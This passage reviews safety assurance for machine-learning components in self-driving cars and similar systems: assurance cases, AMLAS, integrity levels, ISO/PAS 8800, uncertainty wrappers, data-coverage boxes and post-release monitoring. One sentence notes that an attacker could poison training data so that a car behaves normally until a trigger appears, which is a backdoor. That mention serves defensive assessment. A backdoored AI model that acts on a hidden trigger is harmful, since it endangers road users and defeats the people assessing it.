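For the wider assurance case, developers must also show that their assumptions about the roads are valid, that the performance they require of the detector is enough to make the whole car safe, and that the training process and data were adequate.

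To test some of these links, the group trained a small network on street photographs and examined its feature maps, internal grids that show where in an image the network responds to a certain pattern. They picked out ten that responded mainly to the lower body, then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images from Munich. These maps were active for the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases before masking and in 5 to 25% afterwards.

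The group concluded that the network had learned to look for particular body parts, which a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed. A tester who knows this can collect images of people whose legs are hidden. But the numbers make the experiment look more striking than it is. A map that responds to legs should stop responding when the legs disappear, and the group did not report how many more pedestrians the network missed as a result. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary test sets can fail to reveal a weakness than that this network had a dangerous one.

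The group also assessed a technique that exhaustively searches the neighbourhood of an image for small changes that would fool the network. The result is sound within that neighbourhood, but it holds only for the images chosen as starting points, and its relation to performance on the road is unclear. Burton and colleagues concluded that existing evaluation methods provide "evidence of only limited value" for an assurance case, but hoped that a combination of them might be convincing.

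It is hard to say when such an argument is finished, because every claim needs evidence, the evidence needs an argument for trusting it, and two competent assessors could stop at different points. Burton and colleagues acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on which combination of techniques was sufficient, but argued that spelling out the doubts at least makes the choice easier to justify. An assessor given an argument rather than a bare score can reject one link, such as the claim that the test images are representative, and ask for better evidence on that point. Burton continued this work with Benjamin Herd in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, on how uncertainty affects confidence in safety arguments.

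Habli and Hawkins, the York members of the group, helped turn the approach into a procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the assurance case, and developers fill in the template with their own evidence.

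The worked example is a stop sign detector. Developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then derive three requirements from that figure, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

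The developers then translate these into a target that a machine-learning team can use, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. The detector also has to meet the target in rain, fog and glare, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.

With a camera taking 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate just under 1% allows a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the car depends on a later component to ignore brief detections. As in the dark-coat problem, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still reach a 95% detection rate if a tester pools the frames from all signs.

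Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the three original requirements, which is the kind of link Burton's group wanted. But they leave confidence arguments out of the first-stage template for clarity, although they say such arguments may be appropriate there. A team that only fills in the template could fail to address the doubts that the 2019 paper was about.

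Teams have nonetheless taken AMLAS beyond the workshops, applying it in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and it has informed guidance for defence. It mainly covers supervised learning that ends before release, so it would not cover the reinforcement-learning system for which Bragg and Habli sketched an assurance case.

### Adding the difficulty of the task to the integrity level

Simon Diemert, Laure Millet, Jonathan Groves and Jeffrey Joyce wanted to keep a graded scheme. In their WAISE 2023 paper, *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (dblp, *42nd SAFECOMP Workshops 2023*, 2023), they proposed combining the usual integrity level with the complexity of the task the AI performs.

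Suppose a failure of a runway-sign reader and a failure of a pedestrian detector would be equally serious. Ordinary grading would give both components the same level and the same list of methods. But airport signs have standard colours and lettering, while pedestrians vary in shape, carry things and are sometimes hidden behind vans. If complexity also counts, the pedestrian detector gets the higher grade, and its developers have to do more.

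*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the more traditional view that the technology makes no difference to the safety integrity level (SIL). An analyst treats the control system as a black box and sets the SIL according to what would happen if it went wrong. The two views are compatible if the ordinary level states how safe the component must be and the extra grade states how much work it will take to make it that safe.

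*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers a table that prescribes safety measures for AI at each safety integrity level (SIL). These measures should be as effective as the traditional ones at the same level, but in practice developers can hardly show that they are. The target at SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. If one image counts as one demand, a detector that errs on 1% of images fails 100 to 1,000 times as often as that.

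A supporter of AI integrity levels could answer that ordinary software does not meet such targets by measurement either, since its levels stand for rigour, as Khlaaf explains. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Engineers have long experience with reviews and coverage on ordinary code but much less with the methods that a table for neural networks would list, so a high grade might mean a lot of work without much safety.

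ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have also tried grading AI systems by risk. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes a draft of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 that gives a qualitative overview of risk levels. ISO and IEC published the report in 2024. Peter Bernard Ladkin, who examined it critically, still considers how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses an open question.

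### New standards for cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification" from 2024, was written for learned components in cars. According to the testing company UL Solutions, it covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by wrong outputs, development errors or hardware faults in the car's AI elements.

In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO chose to offer principles for building an assurance argument for each project. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) quotes ISO's statement that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product that would make the remaining risk acceptable. ISO's approach is close to that of Burton's group and AMLAS, and very different from a table of methods for each level.

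Joyce, Groves and Millet, who wrote the AI integrity-level proposal with a fourth author, were among those who gave this talk, at a European Space Agency conference. Two years after their proposal, they recommended ISO/PAS 8800 to other industries as an interim solution. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a different approach from grading, but they may still favour grading, which could help to decide how much evidence an argument needs.

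Aviation has taken longer. SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aircraft, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. In 2023 Dmitriev and colleagues thought it might take several more years to be completed and accepted. By then the European aviation regulator, EASA, had published guidance listing the objectives it expected to apply. Dmitriev's team compared this guidance with their own list for DAL C and found that it had no counterpart for several of their objectives, including traceability and statement coverage, which a network cannot provide in a useful form. If the new standard follows this groundwork, it will probably resemble DO-178C in listing objectives to meet, with new ones for data and training. That would be closest to Dmitriev's approach, though developers would no longer have to fit a network to rules written for ordinary code.

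*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that current railway standards still do not fully address AI, so operators do not use it for functions that need a high SIL.

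## Measuring and monitoring uncertainty in use

Even a detector that has passed every assessment will sometimes miss a pedestrian. Kläs and Vollmer started from this problem in a position paper at the first WAISE in 2018. They noted that one response is to keep learned components out of safety-critical functions. As an alternative, they discussed putting the component inside a system with ordinary, checkable rules and having it report how likely each answer is to be wrong. If the component reported that it could easily be wrong about a stop sign, the car could check its GPS position or slow down to take more pictures.

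A test score is too coarse to measure a model's uncertainty in use. Kläs and Vollmer cite a traffic-sign model with an error rate of 0.54%. That rate is an average over the test images, so it is probably too low for a sign in fog and too high for one in clear daylight.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Kläs and Vollmer divide uncertainty by its source:

- **Model fit** covers the errors a model makes on clean data from the right conditions. Ordinary testing measures it.
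- **Data quality** covers the extra errors that come from poor input, such as rain, low sun or a damaged lens. Developers often filter out dark or blurred images before testing, so they have to test these conditions separately, and the car has to measure them on the road.
- **Scope compliance** is about whether the model is working where its developers meant it to work. A reader of German traffic signs can leave its scope by crossing a border. A related problem arises if the developers collected images only from May to October, because their test data will then contain hardly any snow-covered signs.

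The error rate from an ordinary test is therefore a lower limit on the total uncertainty, because the other two sources add to it. Statisticians more often separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, but Kläs and Vollmer found that distinction too blurred to be useful in practice. Their classification has the advantage that each source needs a different remedy.

A model can also end up outside its scope because the world changes, even if it is still used in the same place. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) gives the example of a model for all German traffic signs valid in 2016. In 2017 Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs.

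The classification has since appeared in a German specification published in January 2024, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, although Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification.

### The uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software around a trained model that estimates the chance that each of the model's answers is wrong, without changing the answers. Kläs and Sembach presented the mathematics at WAISE in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). At WAISE 2020, Kläs and Jöckel presented a framework for building wrappers, using pedestrian detection as their example.

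Kläs argues against letting a model estimate its own uncertainty, because the information needed to judge an answer is often useless for producing it. For example, an image's low resolution is a good reason to trust the result less, but knowing about it doesn't help a model find a pedestrian, so training tends to discard this information.

Developers build and use a wrapper as follows:

1. They choose factors that could affect the error rate, such as rain or darkness.
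2. They run the model on a set of data and use a decision tree to divide the operating conditions into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "dry daylight" and another "dark and raining".
3. They run the model on fresh data and count the errors in each group.
4. They replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence bound, so that a small, lucky sample does not make a group look safe.
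5. On the road, the wrapper looks up the group for the present situation and adjusts its estimate for the chance that the model is out of scope.

An illustrative example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the "dry daylight" group has 1,000 fresh test cases and the detector makes no errors. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is u, the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 99.9% upper bound is the value of u at which this chance falls to 0.1%:

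u = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69%.

For the adjustment, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the formula

total uncertainty ≤ u(1 − p) + p,

where p is the chance of being out of scope. The formula treats every answer outside the scope as wrong. This is pessimistic, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a model was not meant for. If the detector has a 95% chance of being in scope, p is 0.05 and the total is 0.0069 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 5.7%.

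Nearly all of this total comes from p, the chance of being out of scope. With a million more test cases, the total would still be at least 5%, but a position check that cut p to 0.1% would bring it down to about 0.8%.

Counting errors becomes impractical when the acceptable rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a detector errs less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about three million independent cases without an error. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but hundreds of them may show the same pedestrian, so those frames are not independent. Showing this for every group in the tree takes about three million such cases per group.

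Kläs's group has worked on some of the wrapper's weaknesses. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends it to series of images. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) addresses the sharp boundaries between groups, where slightly more rain can make the estimate jump.

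Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, also applied wrappers outside driving, to small neural networks that identify types of blood cell. They scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For lymphocytes, using the average error rate as the estimate for every cell would have scored 0.00468. A simple wrapper scored 0.00286, and adding information on how densely similar cells cluster lowered this to 0.00279.

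That is a real improvement, but the study is a weak test of the wrapper's guarantees. All 100 blood donors were healthy, and the team built no scope check because every sample was in scope. A laboratory would want to use such a system on sick people too. The data for the confidence bounds covered 2.3 million cells but only 33 donors, so the bounds may well be too optimistic for the next donor.

### A safety target for stop signs

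Kläs and colleagues also showed how a wrapper's estimates could be used in an assurance case. In their simplified example, a car must stop at stop signs on German public roads. The learned component must not miss a sign without giving a warning in more than 0.2% of cases, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. They have 100,000 test images of stop signs.

If testing is the only evidence, the component passes with fewer than 149 misses. The table shows the highest failure rate that the tests may support as the team takes more into account. Each row adds to those above it.

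| What the calculation includes | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% chance of being out of scope | 0.15% |
| A runtime monitor that catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that detects most driving outside Germany | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

The 30% is itself a cautious bound. In the example the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or roughly 43%, but 200 misses are too few to justify that figure at such high confidence.

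In the last row, Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a miss, so a labelling error in one image per thousand more than cancels the gain from the GPS check. With testing alone, the permitted number of misses would fall from below 149 to below 64. Many teams would find it hard to label images that accurately, and those who ignore the problem will overestimate their system's safety.

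Kläs and colleagues recommend general methods for recognising unfamiliar input but would not yet count them in the uncertainty calculation. Developers can measure how often such a method raises a false alarm on familiar data, but they would need a representative sample of unfamiliar data to measure how often it fails to raise one. A GPS check that a system is in Germany doesn't need such a sample, because the border is on a map.

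### Looking for gaps with boxes

To judge whether a component is in scope, engineers need to know what its training data cover. Ashmore and Hill offered simple techniques for this in *Boxing Clever*, another paper from WAISE 2018. They treat each training example as a list of d numbers and rescale each number to between 0 and 1, so the examples become points in a d-dimensional cube. A box is a part of this cube with a lower and an upper limit for each number, for example speeds of 30 to 50 km/h at temperatures below freezing.

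Ashmore and Hill first use the boxes to measure how evenly the data are spread. They place a box around each example, large enough to hold ten examples if the whole set were uniform, and count the examples it actually holds. With n examples in d dimensions, each side of the box has length (10/n)^(1/d). They think the developer may need a special justification if the crowded boxes hold more than 1,000 times as many examples as the sparse ones.

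The method finds gaps in the data by expanding a box from a random point until it meets examples in every direction. In a well-known dataset of iris measurements, the largest empty box filled more than a quarter of the cube and corresponded to flowers with long but narrow petals. A botanist could say whether such flowers are rare in nature or whether the collector overlooked them. For a car, an empty box at "dark and snowing" would be a reason to collect more data or to avoid driving in those conditions.

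The same boxes can reveal distribution shift. Ashmore and Hill draw a series of boxes, one inside the next, that contain about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training examples. During use, the system counts how many new inputs land in each. If the largest box contains only 60% of them, a chi-squared test shows whether chance could explain the difference. A single input well inside a box that contains no training examples is also a warning. These checks need little computing power, so a small onboard computer could run them.

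The method suits tables of measurements much better than photographs, as Ashmore and Hill acknowledge. For a million grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, d = 10,000. By their formula, a box that should hold ten images would span 99.9% of the brightness range of every pixel, so it would exclude almost nothing. They suggest first reducing images to fewer dimensions. A developer could also apply the boxes to the recorded conditions, such as light, speed and temperature, instead of the pixels.

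Later methods compare distributions more closely. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) builds on SafeML, which collects a batch of inputs during use and measures its statistical distance from the training data. If the distance is too large, the system can call in an operator. The original SafeML gave no guidance on how many inputs to collect or how large a distance to accept. Waiting for a batch is also a drawback in driving, because the car may hit an unfamiliar pedestrian before the batch is complete.

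### A driving licence for the car

In *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?*, presented at WAISE, Li, Zhang and Kaloudi (2018) suggested that assessors deciding whether a vehicle may go on the road could treat its software like a taxi driver. Passengers trust a taxi driver's licence as a sign of enough training, a sound mind and good physical health, without asking how the driver makes decisions.

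For a vehicle, Li and colleagues replace driver training with a data set that covers everything a driving school teaches. They replace the mental health check with a search for malicious code, since an attacker could tamper with the training data so that the car behaves normally until it meets a certain trigger. Physical health means working sensors and controls, and a safe response when one of them fails. They add that a licence may not be valid abroad. Lane markings are white in Sweden and yellow in Norway, for example, so a car trained in one country may misread them in the other.

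The proposal is a useful checklist, but the analogy fails because a data set that covered the whole driving syllabus could still leave out most of what a driver needs to know. Li and colleagues note that when a car takes longer than usual to brake, a human driver realises that the road is slippery and slows down. Examiners don't usually test this, because they regard it as human nature. Driving schools also don't teach pupils to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

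Koopman and Wagner (2020) make this objection in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, a WAISE paper. They argue that a short driving test is enough for humans only because it comes with a minimum age, supervised lessons, compulsory insurance and long experience of how people develop, and that no equivalent test exists for the maturity of a machine's judgement. The idea of a driving test for machines remains popular. Fortune (2024) reported that Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre for autonomous vehicles, wanted a national driver's test in the United States to set minimum standards of basic competence. A test makes sense for keeping cars that fall below those standards off the road, but passing it is weak evidence that a car is ready to be deployed.

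### Deploying before the evidence is complete

Koopman and Wagner aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning that self-driving cars do less harm than human drivers would. They doubt that anyone can demonstrate this before release. Even a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests would know too little about rare events.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens about once in 100 million miles. Each kind has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recorded data, so about 18 will probably be missing. Together, those 18 would happen once every five or six million miles.

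*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini's message to a system-safety mailing list, restates an argument he made with Bev Littlewood in 1993 that a limited period of operation before certification adds almost nothing to confidence in a very low accident rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets Dietterich's target of one death in 10⁸ hours would take about 300 million hours of operation without a death, and a later software update could put the result in doubt.

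Only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. Koopman and Wagner propose accepting less certainty at the start in exchange for stricter obligations afterwards. Developers would test as much as is practical and follow established engineering standards, including ISO 26262 for the conventional software. They would then have to expect the car to be safe, while admitting that they might be wrong.

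After release, Koopman and Wagner would have the developer track safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For instance, if the safety case depends on the car keeping at least two metres from pedestrians, the developer would count how often it comes closer and correct the cause before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Wagner consider it unacceptable to wait for several fatal crashes before acting. They argue that if near misses are much more common than crashes, a company that corrects the causes of its near misses can generally gain confidence in the car faster than crashes occur.

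This is more realistic than demanding proof in advance, but it depends on the car detecting its near misses. If its detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the car will not record how close it came unless another sensor picks the pedestrian up. The proposal also depends on its fourth part, a strong safety culture. Koopman and Wagner warn companies not to lower their initial standards on the grounds that an update can fix the bugs later. A company in a hurry has a strong incentive to do so, and a regulator would find its culture much harder to inspect than its test results.

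### Residual risk and general-purpose AI in 2026

Three of the four people behind the stop-sign calculation had position papers in SafeComp's 2026 programme. One of them, Jan Reich, co-wrote "False Confidence in Residual-Risk Estimates" with Ioannis Sorokos. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. According to the paper's full title, safety cases for automated driving need arguments, tied to specific claims, that verification and validation are credible.

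The stop-sign example shows why a precise number can mislead. Its 0.05% chance of being out of scope rests partly on expert judgement. If the true figure were 0.2%, and the car could not detect that it was out of scope, this alone would use up the whole safety target, and even a perfect test result would not be enough to meet it.

Kläs's paper on general-purpose AI, written with Rasmus Adler and two others, is about generative tasks, such as writing text. A wrapper needs someone to mark each test answer right or wrong, which is straightforward when the task is recognizing a stop sign. DNV's *A practical guide to uncertainty estimation methods for large language models* explains why this is harder for text, using the example of a question about a pig stuck in a pipe. In the oil and gas industry, a "pig" is an inspection device, so a sensible answer for a farmer would be wrong for a pipeline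 engineer.

Conformal prediction, the main alternative to wrappers with a statistical guarantee, produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. According to *Conf-Gen* (2026), it does not directly apply to generative models either. The paper adapts a related method to them by relaxing the method's theoretical assumptions.
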